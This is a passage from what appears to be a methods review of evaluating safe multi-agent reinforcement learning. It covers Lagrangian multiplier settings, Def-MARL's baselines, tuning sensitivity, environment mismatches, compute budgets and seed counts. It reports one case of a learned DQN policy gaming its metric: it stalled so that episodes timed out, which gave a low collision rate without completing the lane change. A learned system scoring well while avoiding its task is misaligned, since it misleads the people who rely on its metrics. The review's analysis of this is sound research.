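Cost changed much less than reward in these sweeps. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the threshold of 25 in all but one configuration. For methods that steer cost towards a positive threshold, poor shared settings may therefore distort comparisons of task performance more than comparisons of safety.

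### The multiplier in MAPPO-Lagrangian

The published multiplier settings for MAPPO-Lagrangian are hard to determine. Gu and colleagues list a multiplier learning rate of 0.001 and a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78 in their appendix, but their pseudocode resets each agent's multiplier to 0 at every iteration. Zhang and colleagues treat 0.78 as the multiplier's starting value and report that the official code uses a learning rate of 0.0000001, 10,000 times lower than the paper's. The code's README gives no multiplier settings, so the evidence for the lower rate is Zhang and colleagues' report.

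The difference in learning rate changes what kind of algorithm MAPPO-Lagrangian is. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.78 and the excess cost averages 1 over 100,000 updates, about as long as Def-MARL's shortest training runs on the particle tasks. The multiplier rises by 0.01, to 0.79, at a rate of 0.0000001, but by 100 at a rate of 0.001. With the lower rate, MAPPO-Lagrangian is in effect a fixed-penalty method, and the multiplier's starting value determines how cautious the policy will be. The reset in the pseudocode would produce a third behaviour, because the multiplier could never build up from one iteration to the next.

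Neither rate works well if the cost threshold is zero, because the multiplier can then never fall. Zhang and colleagues show this with a short derivation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total task cost, which training tries to minimise, and let $h(x_k)$ be positive when the state $x_k$ at step $k$ is unsafe. The cost of a violation at that step is then $\max\{0, h(x_k)\}$, and with a threshold of zero the Lagrangian objective is

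$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda \sum_k \max\{0,\ h(x_k)\}.$$

Training changes the policy to lower $L$ and changes $\lambda$ to raise it. The slope with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} = \sum_k \max\{0,\ h(x_k)\} \ \ge\ 0.$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so $\lambda$ stops rising only if the data contain no violations. With a positive threshold $d$, the slope would be the same sum minus $d$, which can be negative.

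A growing $\lambda$ makes training unstable because the gradient with respect to the policy includes the violation term's gradient multiplied by $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues clip their gradients and use an optimiser that rescales them, so the instability in their runs may come less from large steps than from the safety term outweighing the task objective.

An experimenter who sets the threshold to zero therefore has two bad options: a very low multiplier learning rate, which turns the method into a fixed penalty, or a higher one, which lets the multiplier grow for as long as violations occur.

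The evidence on positive thresholds is more mixed. According to OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. Large values can lead to low reward, and small ones to violations. But when Tomilin and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate in single-agent PPO-Lagrangian from 3 to 30, cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on Point Goal and Point Push, and between 22.3 and 28.3 on Reacher Reach.

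These findings are compatible if the sensitivity depends on the threshold and on how widely the rate varies. Tomilin and colleagues used a threshold of 25 and varied the rate over a tenfold range, whereas the two rates for MAPPO-Lagrangian differ by a factor of 10,000. Poor results for a Lagrangian method at a threshold of zero are therefore weak evidence of how it performs at a positive threshold.

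### Def-MARL's comparison and its own settings

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with six baselines on eight simulated tasks, six with particles and two with HalfCheetah robots. All methods trained for the same number of updates with three seeds, and each trained policy faced 32 starting conditions. The baselines were:

- a collision penalty with a weight of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5
- MAPPO-Lagrangian with a starting multiplier of 1 or 5 and the very low learning rate
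- MAPPO-Lagrangian with a starting multiplier of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.003.

They describe 0.003 as the lowest rate at which MAPPO-Lagrangian did not ignore the safety constraint, which is three times the rate in the paper by Gu and colleagues. They left out MACPO because earlier results showed it performing about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian while taking much longer to train.

Teams trained with the smallest penalty weight or a starting multiplier of 1 generally performed the task well but had frequent violations, while those trained with the largest weight or a starting multiplier of 5 were safe but performed poorly. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and had much lower task costs. On plots of safety against task cost, it was closest to the ideal corner in all eight tasks, although this distance depends on how the axes are scaled.

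Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Def-MARL did well everywhere, while no single baseline did. Their results support the stronger claim that even the best of the six baselines, picked separately for each task, was further from the ideal corner than Def-MARL. Picking a baseline for each task in effect gives the baselines a small tuning budget.

However, the multiplier hardly moves at the very low learning rate, so five of the six baselines had a practically fixed weight on safety and only one really learned its weight. Each penalty weight was also five times the one before, so a value such as 0.2 might have beaten both 0.1 and 0.5. The comparison is good evidence that Def-MARL is better than baselines with those particular fixed weights, but much weaker evidence that it is better than methods that learn the multiplier.

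Zhang and colleagues partly fill this gap with a further experiment on a task in which each agent has its own goal. They trained three more Lagrangian versions that, like Def-MARL, used the worst violation in an episode instead of the sum. With a multiplier learning rate of 0.1, the policy was unsafe. With 0.2 or 0.3, training was unstable and the final task cost was much higher than Def-MARL's. The multiplier kept rising throughout. These results make it less likely that one poorly chosen learning rate explains the earlier result, but the experiment still covers only one task with a threshold of zero.

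Zhang and colleagues also state that Def-MARL achieved its results "without any hyperparameter tuning". Their own tests show that its settings do matter. One of them is the caution setting from the line-up task described earlier, a safety margin $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5. An agent accepts only budgets for which its learned safety estimate is below $-\xi$. The full results for that task are:

| Safety margin $\xi$ | Agent safety rate | Task cost |
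|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| 0.4 (used in the main comparison) | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |

Halving Def-MARL's margin from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the share of unsafe agents from 1.4% to 3.5%. The margin therefore controls a trade-off, as a penalty weight does. But it acts only at execution, so the experimenter can change it without retraining, while each new penalty weight requires another training run, which took about five hours on the hardware used. A budget that counts only training runs would thus let the experimenter try many margins for Def-MARL with the single run needed to test one penalty weight.

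During training, Def-MARL draws its budgets at random from a range whose upper limit has to suit the task. For the particle tasks, Zhang and colleagues calculated this limit from the highest possible cost per step and the episode length. For the HalfCheetah tasks, they first trained plain MAPPO with several seeds and doubled the largest task cost that occurred. Those extra runs should count toward Def-MARL's tuning effort.

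The exact ceiling is not critical. In a task where three agents cover three goals, ceilings from 0.5 to 1.5 times the chosen value gave safety rates of 98% to 99% and almost the same task cost. At a quarter of the chosen value, the safety rate fell to 93.8%. At twice the chosen value, the safety rate stayed at 99.0%, but the task cost rose by 41%. The network that estimates safety also had two layers in one particle task and one layer in the others.

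The claim "without any hyperparameter tuning" is therefore too strong, as is the related claim that all settings were the same in every environment. The results do support a narrower claim, that one safety margin and a simple rule for the budget range worked well in all eight tasks without a separate search for each. None of the six baselines had this useful property.

### Measuring sensitivity

Def-MARL's claim is about how much a method depends on tuning for each task. Adkins and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They first put the results from different environments on a common scale. If $p(e,h)$ is a method's average performance in environment $e$ with setting $h$, its normalised score is

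$$\Gamma(e,h) = \frac{p(e,h)-p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e)-p_5(e)},$$

where $p_5(e)$ and $p_{95}(e)$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment. For a set $E$ of environments, the method's sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\ -\ \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h).$$

The first term is the average score with the best setting for each environment, and the second is the average score with the best single setting for all of them. An invented example with two warehouses shows the difference:

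| Setting | Narrow aisles | Open floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With separate tuning, the user picks X for the narrow aisles and Y for the open floor, for an average of 0.85. The best single setting, Z, averages 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15. A paper with separate tuning for each task would report 0.85, but a user who needs one setting for both warehouses would get only 0.70.

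Adkins and colleagues used this measure to test six ways of rescaling the data that single-agent PPO learns from. None both improved performance and reduced sensitivity. Three raised the score with per-task tuning but also raised sensitivity. For two of those three, sensitivity rose more than the score, which by definition means that their best single setting across tasks did worse than plain PPO's. Those two therefore improved on PPO only when tuned for each task.

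Sensitivity should always appear next to the tuned score, because a method that fails at every setting has a sensitivity near zero. Sensitivity also depends on the choice of environments, and Adkins and colleagues warn that an author could make a method look less sensitive by adding easy ones where every setting works.

Their experiments measured only reward. For a team of robots, the safe-success rate could replace $\Gamma$, since that rate already runs from 0 to 1 in every task. Testing Def-MARL's claim this way would mean running Def-MARL and its baselines at several hyperparameter settings in every environment.

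### Performance at different tuning budgets

A user with time for three training runs may need a different method from one with time for a hundred. Adkins and colleagues partly capture this by plotting the score against the number of hyperparameters tuned for each environment. For some versions of PPO, the score levelled off after three, while for others it kept rising with each one added. The ranking of plain PPO and one of the rescaled versions also changed with the number tuned. They also report the fewest hyperparameters a user must tune to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

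A more direct curve shows the performance a user can expect after trying $m$ settings. An experimenter can calculate it from a single sweep. Suppose the sweep covers $n$ settings, with scores from the lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to the highest, $s_{(n)}$. If the user tries $m$ of them at random and keeps the best, the expected score is

$$B(m) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{m-1}}{\binom{n}{m}}\; s_{(i)}.$$

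The fraction is the probability that setting $i$ is the best of the $m$ settings drawn, which happens when the other $m-1$ all rank below it.

As a small example, Tomilin and colleagues tried entropy coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on Point Push. The rewards were 4.7, 25.3 and 70.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 53.5, 50.3 and 29.3 for FOCOPS. The formula then gives:

| Settings tried | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
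|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| 2 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 53.5 |

FOCOPS is the better choice for someone who can try only one setting, and PPO-Lagrangian is better for someone who can try all three. Three values and three seeds are far too few for a real comparison, but the example shows why a paper should report the number of settings tried for each method.

The calculation behind the curve also counts an unsafe setting in FOCOPS's favor, which is an easy mistake to make. The highest FOCOPS reward, 53.5, came with a cost of 26.4, above the threshold of 25.

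### Choosing settings when safety matters

Selecting hyperparameters by reward alone picks the least safe value of any setting that trades safety for reward. In the Def-MARL table, it would select a margin of 0, which leaves 6.6% of agents unsafe, even though another margin reached 100% safety. A method without such a setting would keep its usual safety rate, so the comparison would make Def-MARL look less safe because of how the experimenter tuned it.

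PPO-Sauté, another single-agent method in CRAX, is an extreme case. It tells the agent how much of its cost allowance is left and penalises it once the allowance runs out. In the sweep on Reacher Reach, the setting with the highest reward scored 194.4 with a cost of 102.2, about four times the threshold. The default setting's reward was only 24.8 in that sweep, but with ten seeds in the main experiment it reached 176.6 at a cost of 6.2. Selecting by reward would have discarded a setting that can be nearly as good at the task and far safer.

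Selecting by cost alone fails in the opposite way. In the same sweep, the setting with the lowest cost had a reward of −135.3.

The next table applies two selection rules to all the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried for four methods on Point Push. The first rule selects the setting with the highest reward. The second does the same, but only among settings with a cost below 25.

| Method (single-agent) | Highest reward | Its cost | Highest reward with cost below 25 | Its cost |
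|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 82.1 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 24.6 |
| PPO-PID | 81.4 | 25.1 | 75.3 | 24.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.2 | 24.9 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| FOCOPS | 71.2 | 24.0 | 71.2 | 24.0 |

P3O ranks first under one rule and last under the other. The sweeps differed in length and used only three seeds per setting, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the change.

The second rule is right in principle, but its sharp cut-off heavily penalizes methods that target the threshold. It excludes PPO-PID's best setting for an average cost of 25.1, although the difference between 24.9 and 25.1 is probably noise. P3O might well have passed with little loss of reward if it had been trained with a threshold of 24.

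A better rule allows for this uncertainty. For each setting $h$, let $\bar C_i(h)$ be the mean episodic cost of agent $i$ over the tuning runs and $s_i(h)$ the standard error of that mean. A setting is eligible if

$$\max_i\big(\bar C_i(h) + 2\,s_i(h)\big) \le d,$$

so that even the agent with the highest cost is clearly below the threshold $d$. Among the eligible settings, the experimenter picks the one with the highest success rate, or the highest return if the claim is about solving the constrained Markov game. If no setting is eligible, the experimenter picks the one that exceeds the threshold by the least and reports that the method did not meet it.

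Methods whose cost settles exactly at the threshold will rarely pass this test unless they train with a slightly lower threshold. Every method should therefore be allowed to tune its training threshold, while the evaluation threshold stays the same for all. For a claim about incidents, a minimum joint safety rate replaces the cost threshold, again with an allowance for uncertainty.

The experimenter has to fix the selection rule, search ranges and budget before the first tuning run, and choose settings using different starting positions from those in the final test. The chosen setting then needs new training runs with fresh seeds, because its tuning score is partly due to luck. A method that tried 30 settings had more chances to get a lucky score than one that tried three.

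## Matched environments, information and computation

Equally tuned methods are comparable only if they were also tested on the same task. Environments with the same name can differ, because researchers often adapt a benchmark to suit their question, keep its name and describe the changes in an appendix.

### One name, several environments

The multi-agent particle environments show how much can change. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) found these environments in 33 of the 75 papers they reviewed for *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. The table lists the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose for Def-MARL, with distances in the simulator's units. Each agent has a radius of 0.05.

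| What can differ | Def-MARL's particle tasks | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The group's own modified code | Another version may change any setting below |
| Obstacles | Three small discs added to four of the six tasks | Without them, agents can hit only each other |
| Agents and density | 3 agents, in most tasks on a floor of 1.5 by 1.5 | 6 agents on the same floor form five times as many pairs |
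| Sensing range | 0.5 | A longer range leaves more room to brake |
| Dynamics | Agents control their acceleration | Agents that control their velocity can stop at once |
| Episode length | 128 steps of 0.03 seconds | Longer episodes leave more time for violations |
| Reset rule | Random starting positions | Unsafe starts cause violations that no policy can prevent |
| Cost definition | Unsafe on contact (in one task, also on losing touch with the team) | A safety margin also counts near misses |
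| Threshold | No violations | A positive threshold tolerates some |

Some of these settings interact. In Def-MARL's tasks, an agent's speed is at most 1 along each axis and can change by at most 1 per second, so braking from full speed along one axis takes a distance of $v^2/2a = 0.5$. An agent driving straight at a small obstacle senses it when their centres are 0.5 apart and touches it when they are 0.1 apart, which leaves 0.4 for braking. Unless a teammate warns it, the agent has to swerve or stay below a speed of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.4}$, about 0.89. Two agents that meet head-on share the 0.4, so each has a limit of about 0.63. With a sensing range of 1, the agent could stop for the obstacle from full speed, and the head-on limit would rise to 0.95. The same algorithm would probably look safer in a paper that used the longer range.

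Episode length can matter as much. An episode of 128 steps lasts 3.84 seconds. If another paper used episodes half as long, an agent that starts and finishes at rest could cover at most 0.92 along one axis, so some goals on a floor 1.5 wide would be out of reach. Success rates would fall, and each safety rate would be measured over half as much driving.

Cost definitions vary too. In the HalfCheetah tasks, Gu and colleagues set a safety distance of 9 m, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe the constraint as not colliding with a moving wall and allow no violations.

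Another difference is how costs combine across agents. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) averages the cost over all agents at every step, following the convention of the SafePO software suite. Like a team total, this average can meet a threshold even when one agent exceeds its own threshold.

Test settings can greatly change a result, as a single-agent example shows. The paper and released code for LeWorldModel, a method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, specify different tests for the same navigation task. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports both tests on the released network. The network succeeded in 84% of trials with the code's settings (goal 25 steps ahead, limit of 50 steps) and 14% with the paper's settings (goal 100 steps ahead, limit of 150 steps).

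*Minari* (2026) describes a library of shared datasets for research on learning from stored data. It warns that scores can become incomparable if the time limit changes, the simulator version differs, or a wrapper (a layer of code that changes how an environment behaves) is missing. The library therefore stores an environment specification with each dataset, rebuilds the environment from it, and can check the user's software versions. Researchers who compare safe methods could likewise publish one specification and test every method in the environment built from it.

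### StarCraft scores in earlier papers

The best-documented case of incomparable scores comes from cooperative learning without safety constraints. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of agents fights short battles on various maps. QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the review by Gorsane and colleagues, learns a value for each agent's actions and uses a small network to combine these values. An older method, VDN, adds them up.

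QMIX's scores on the MMM2 map varied between papers. Differences in environment version and training length explained part of the variation, but Gorsane and colleagues still found different scores in papers that matched on both and on every other reported detail. The remaining variation must come from unreported details.

This is a strong reason for experimenters to run baselines themselves rather than copy scores from other papers. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran its baselines with matched observations, training budgets, seeds and evaluation. On MMM2, QMIX won 74.2% of battles and MAPPO won 81.4%. The 7-point gap is informative because both methods ran under the same conditions, but other papers should not reuse the 74.2% as QMIX's score.

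The choice of maps can matter as much as the settings. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original results, which covered 14 maps with five training runs per algorithm. Across all 14 maps, QMIX outperformed VDN and learned faster. They then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection at the time. On these six maps, QMIX no longer outperformed VDN, and VDN learned faster.

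An author could therefore have supported either conclusion by choosing the maps after seeing the results. The same is possible in safe learning, because the number of obstacles in Zheng and colleagues' transport task changes which method has fewer violations. Gorsane and colleagues recommend that environment designers specify a compulsory set of tasks. Without one, authors can at least list their tasks before the first run and report the results for all of them.

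### Unequal information

Two methods can run in exactly the same environment and still know different things about it.

**Equations of motion.** Many safety filters use equations that model how the robots move. *Model predictive control* (MPC), a standard technique in robotics, does too. At every step, it calculates the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first one and plans again. MAPPO-Lagrangian has to learn the effects of its actions by trial and error. If a filtered policy has fewer collisions than MAPPO-Lagrangian, the difference may come partly from the equations and partly from better learning. Adding the same filter to MAPPO-Lagrangian would separate the two effects.

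A filter that uses the same equations as the simulator has a perfect model, which is never available for a real robot. A fairer test would change the robots' mass or add a delay in the simulator without updating the filter.

Patel and Truong's method, Co2PO, gives agents a shared message board. Each agent predicts from its own observations whether it is about to incur a cost. If the risk is high, it posts a summary of its state, its intention and a signal that it may yield, which other agents can use to choose their actions. On a set of speed-limit tasks, Co2PO's best policies that met the cost threshold had a 7% higher average return than MAPPO-Lagrangian's (1,709 versus 1,593).

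Patel and Truong matched the training budget and used the suite's standard settings where these existed, but only Co2PO had a message board. Their ablation studies showed that Co2PO needs the board, which suggests that the extra information accounts for at least part of its lead. Training MAPPO-Lagrangian with the same board would show how much of the lead remains.

The value of messages can also depend on team size. In theory, Def-MARL's agents should exchange messages to agree on the largest budget that any of them has calculated, but Zhang and colleagues switched these messages off in their main experiments. Switching them on made no consistent difference with three agents, but with 512 it reduced the average number of unsafe agents per episode from about 2.6 to 0.5.

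In centralised training, a central critic is the network that estimates how good the whole team's situation is. Comparing methods with and without one is fair if the claim is about finished policies that act on the same observations. It is less fair if the claim is about learning on real robots, where the whole team's state may not be available.

An action mask tells an agent which actions are currently possible, so it does not waste training steps on impossible ones. Yu and colleagues also matched these masks across methods. In safe learning, a mask that also removes dangerous actions is a safety filter, so giving it to only one method would largely determine the result.

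### The drone corridor trial

Def-MARL's drone flights show how several differences in information can combine in one set of results. Three drones must pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals on the other side, without being told which goal to take. In the simulated version, the corridor is too narrow for two agents to pass side by side.

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with MPC in drone flights and did not fly any other learning method. Central MPC plans for all the drones together. In decentralised MPC, each drone plans for itself and assumes that the others will keep their current velocity. Each controller flew from 16 starting arrangements. A flight counted as a success only if the drones covered every goal and all stayed safe throughout, so the reported success figures are safe-success rates.

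| Controller | Uses equations of motion in flight | Plans for all drones together | Has assigned goals | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | No | No | 100% |
| Central MPC | Yes | Yes | No | 0% |
| Central MPC with assigned goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.5% |
| Decentralised MPC | Yes | No | Yes | 62.5% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two central planners (0% and 87.5%), which differ only in whether the drones have assigned goals. The task objective adds up the distance from each goal to its nearest drone. Without assignments, the planner moved only the drone closest to the goals and left the others behind, because no small change to that plan would have improved it. This was a failure of the search, not of central control in general. With three drones and three goals there are only six possible assignments, so a planner that tried them all might have done much better.

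The comparison between 87.5% and 62.5% comes closest to showing how much performance drops when controllers have only local information. Both controllers have assigned goals and the equations of motion, but only the central one has information about what the other drones will do. The decentralised drones sometimes came too close to each other mid-task. Their planning problem then had no solution, and they never reached their goals.

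Def-MARL succeeded in 100% of flights, compared with 87.5% for a planner that had more information and an easier task. This is strong evidence that Def-MARL does not need assigned goals, but weak evidence that it is more reliable, because the gap is only two flights. If the two controllers were equally reliable, there would be about a one in four chance that both failures were the planner's.

The comparison between 100% and 62.5% is the relevant one for a buyer whose robots must decide for themselves from local information. One controller relies on a long training run, and the other on equations and assigned goals. Both controllers have the same objective and no assigned goals only in the comparison between 100% and 0%, but most of that gap comes from the planner's poor search.

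Zhang and colleagues note that MPC requires knowledge of the dynamics, whereas Def-MARL does not. This is true of the algorithm, but Def-MARL learned in a simulator whose equations of motion someone had to write. Both methods therefore relied on a model of the dynamics, Def-MARL before the flight and MPC during it.

In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. Def-MARL and central MPC kept both drones safe in all 16 flights, while decentralised MPC did so in seven. The target was out of sight for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL, 206 with central MPC and 251 with decentralised MPC. Central MPC was thus as safe as Def-MARL here, although its success rate in the corridor was 0%. (For these flights, "safety rate" in the paper means the joint safety rate, unlike in its simulations.)

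### Comparing within classes of access

A fair way to handle unequal information is to sort methods into classes by what their controllers can use at execution:

| Class | What the controller can use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Observations of its surroundings | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
| Local with messages | Also messages that teammates choose to send | Co2PO |
| Local with a model | Local observations and equations of motion | Decentralised MPC, many safety filters |
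| Central | The state of the whole team | Central MPC |

A second label should record what each method used in training. SafeDiSTL, for example, uses the equations of motion only during training. Extra help, such as assigned goals, also needs a label. The experimenter ranks the methods within each class, then reports all the classes in one table using the same measures.

Results are worth reporting across classes because users need to choose between controllers from different classes. A warehouse with accurate equations and a reliable network, for example, should buy the best controller it can run, whatever its class. But these comparisons do not justify crediting a learning algorithm with a lead that may come from the information it uses.

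Comparisons across classes are most informative when the method with less information wins, because an information advantage cannot explain the result. If the method with more information wins, the experimenter can give the other method the same information and repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they gave the central planner assigned goals, and its success rate rose from 0% to 87.5%.

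### Steps, updates and hours

Papers also differ in how they define equal training. The usual units are environment steps, network updates and wall-clock time, and the choice of unit can change which method is more efficient. Suppose two methods reach the same safe-success rate. Method A needs 2 million steps, 200,000 updates and 10 hours. Method B needs 20 million steps, 10,000 updates and 4 hours. A is more efficient in steps, and B is more efficient in updates and time.

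*Equal environment steps* are the fair choice when experience is hard to collect, as on real robots or in a slow simulator. Papers should state whether a step means one step of the whole team or of one agent, because with eight agents the counts differ by a factor of eight.

Giving every method the same number of environment steps can put on-policy methods at a disadvantage. Off-policy methods such as QMIX store past steps and learn from them many times, while on-policy methods such as MAPPO use each batch for a few passes and then discard it. Gorsane and colleagues therefore give on-policy methods ten times as many steps in their default protocol. They argue that this usually takes little extra time with modern simulators.

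That argument does not hold for real robots. At 0.05 seconds per step, 2 million steps take about 28 hours of continuous driving, and 20 million take more than 11 days. A tenfold allowance is reasonable for claims about training in simulation, but it would hide the main weakness of on-policy methods on real robots. On-policy methods may also need the allowance less than they once did. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO and QMIX the same training budget, and MAPPO still won more battles on all six maps (73.3% against 64.8% on average).

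*Equal updates* suit comparisons between closely related methods, such as two versions of one method with the same network and the same amount of data per update. Zhang and colleagues trained Def-MARL and its baselines for equal numbers of updates, at least 100,000 in the particle tasks. Their settings suggest that each update used one full episode from each of 128 parallel simulators, or 16,384 steps. The shortest of these runs would then have used about 1.6 billion steps, over 100 times the 15 million that Zheng and colleagues used in their transport task. Readers can therefore infer little about experience from the number of updates unless the paper also gives the number of steps per update.

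Comparing methods at *equal wall-clock time* is fair for a user with a fixed computer and a deadline. Def-MARL and MAPPO-Lagrangian took about six hours for the same number of updates that the penalty methods made in about five, so in equal time the penalty methods could have made about 20% more updates. The extra updates would probably have changed the results little, because Zhang and colleagues chose training runs long enough for every method to converge. Time matters much more for methods such as the constraint-manifold controller, whose estimated training time was less than a tenth of a common safety filter's.

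Wall-clock time also depends on the hardware, the number of parallel simulators and the quality of the code, so a method may look slow only because its code is unoptimised. All methods should run on the same machine, and the paper should describe it.

A fourth option is to train every method until it stops improving. This is fair for claims about the best achievable policy, provided that no method is stopped early. The report should also show how much training each method needed, most usefully by plotting performance against environment steps and stating the number of updates and hours.

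Computation during execution also needs a limit. The laptop that controlled the drones ran its calculations 50 times a second, so each decision had to be ready within 20 milliseconds. A planner that needs longer may do well in a simulator that pauses for each decision but fail on a real drone.

### Test conditions unlike training

A policy's test conditions often differ from its training conditions, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the experimenter wants to measure how well the policy performs under different conditions. To measure this fairly, the experimenter has to choose the changes deliberately and apply the same ones to every method. The Minari library supports this by storing a separate test environment when the test is meant to differ from the original task.

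A test with more agents can use a larger space or a more crowded one. When Zhang and colleagues tested Def-MARL on larger simulated teams, they enlarged the space to keep the density constant, so the test supports claims about larger warehouses. In the drone corridor, they also flew seven drones instead of three in the same space, which raised the number of pairs from 3 to 21. All nine flights succeeded. This kind of test supports claims about busier warehouses, though nine flights is a small sample. Papers should report the number of agents and the density for both training and testing.

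**Unfamiliar partners.** Agents that train together can come to depend on each other's learned behavior. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *From Multi-agent to Multi-robot*, using a platform that combines a driving simulator with small wheeled robots. They trained six methods on tasks in which robots must change lanes or cross each other's paths, then replaced one randomly chosen robot with a "social agent". The social agent followed a fixed rule for keeping its distance from the robot in front, but perceived that distance with random errors.

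Collision rates rose for most of the methods. Liang and colleagues suggest that centralised training leads robots to adopt a shared strategy that fails when one of them behaves differently. This matters wherever robots share a floor with people or another company's machines. But the comparison was not entirely equal, because two of the methods, MADDPG and MAAC, received extra training before this test.

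The platform can also include social agents in training. A method trained with these agents would have an advantage over one that was not, so a fair comparison trains all methods with the same partners and tests them with a partner that none of them trained with.

Liang and colleagues then moved the trained policies to real robots. One of the six methods was DQN, in which each robot learns independently. In the simulated lane-change task, its collision rate fell to about 2%, among the lowest of the six, but its robots never changed lanes. The robot that should have moved around a stopped one drove as slowly as possible, so the 18-step episode ended before it could hit anything. On the real robots, DQN had the highest collision rate, at 100%, and MAAC had the lowest, at 15%. A longer time limit in the simulator might have exposed DQN's strategy earlier.

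These real-world figures need some caution because each method had only 24 episodes and one of MADDPG's figures is probably a misprint. MADDPG's row lists a 95% collision rate and a 50% success rate, but the two rates add up to 100% in every other row.

**Disturbances.** Real sensors are noisy, and motors don't always carry out commands exactly. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of such disturbances in cooperative teams. It covers more than 82,000 experiments with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO, on 18 tasks that included robotic hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids.

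Researchers have measured *robustness* as the expected return when a disturbance lasts the whole episode, and *resilience* as the expected return when an episode starts in a state caused by a disturbance and then continues normally. In a warehouse, a robot needs robustness to work with a dirty camera, and a team needs resilience to recover after someone pushes a robot out of its lane.

The algorithms' ranking depended on the type of disturbance. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to disturbed observations. Robustness in one test also did not reliably carry over to another. A policy that tolerated small disturbances to every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were wrong. Policies that performed well in normal conditions tended to perform well under mild disturbances too, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances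 grew. Researchers who test only one kind of disturbance should therefore claim robustness only to that kind.

Li and colleagues defined both abilities by return, which can miss a loss of safety. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that deliberately disturbing the observations of a few agents can substantially raise safety costs in methods designed to respect safety constraints, while leaving the task reward about the same. Tests under disturbance should therefore report the joint safety rate or mean episodic cost as well as task success.

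Random noise is a suitable test of ordinary sensor faults, but showing that a method tolerates tampering requires disturbances chosen to do harm. In both cases, every method should face disturbances of the same size, affecting the same number of agents. Any safety filter should receive the same disturbed readings as the policy, because a filter that takes the robots' true positions from the simulator would have an advantage it could not have on a real floor.

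## Random seeds, test episodes and choice of checkpoint

Two methods tested under identical conditions can still get different scores by chance. Some of this variation comes from training, where each run starts from random network weights and explores at random, so the same algorithm produces a different policy every time. Averaging over more seeds reduces its effect on the score. The rest comes from testing, because a fixed policy may collide from some starting positions and not from others, and it shrinks as the number of test episodes grows.

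### Why more episodes cannot replace seeds

Suppose an experimenter trains $S$ policies with different seeds and tests each one in $E$ episodes. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ be the variance of the true violation rate between runs and $\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}$ the average variance between episodes of one policy. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{S\,E}.$$

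Extra episodes shrink only the part that contains $E$. However long the testing goes on, the variance never falls below $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/S$.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, list the result of every run, so their data show how large the two parts can be. They trained a single car with PPO-Lagrangian in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost is more than four times the threshold. In the hardest setting, ten runs had catastrophe rates between 14% and 60%, averaging 31.6%. The table gives the standard error of that average, calculated from the ten rates, and what two other designs would probably have given.

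| Runs | Test episodes per run | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 (the actual design) | 4.1 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 25 | 3.2 points |

Twenty runs with 25 test episodes each would have given a more precise estimate than ten runs with unlimited test episodes. Treating the 500 episodes as independent, regardless of seed, would give a standard error of 2.1 points, about half the true value.

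Seeds matter this much only when the claim is about an algorithm. A warehouse operator about to install one particular policy needs many test episodes of that policy, and the results of other runs of the same algorithm don't matter.

### How many seeds

Tomilin and colleagues used their fast simulator to measure how precision improves with the number of seeds. They trained each of their single-agent algorithms with 20 seeds on eight tasks, then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost from smaller numbers of runs. The average half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still around 30% on the hardest, where some runs never learn a useful policy.

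They conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though they used ten for their main results. Five seeds may be enough to estimate average reward on an easy task, but they are too few to measure how often training goes badly wrong.

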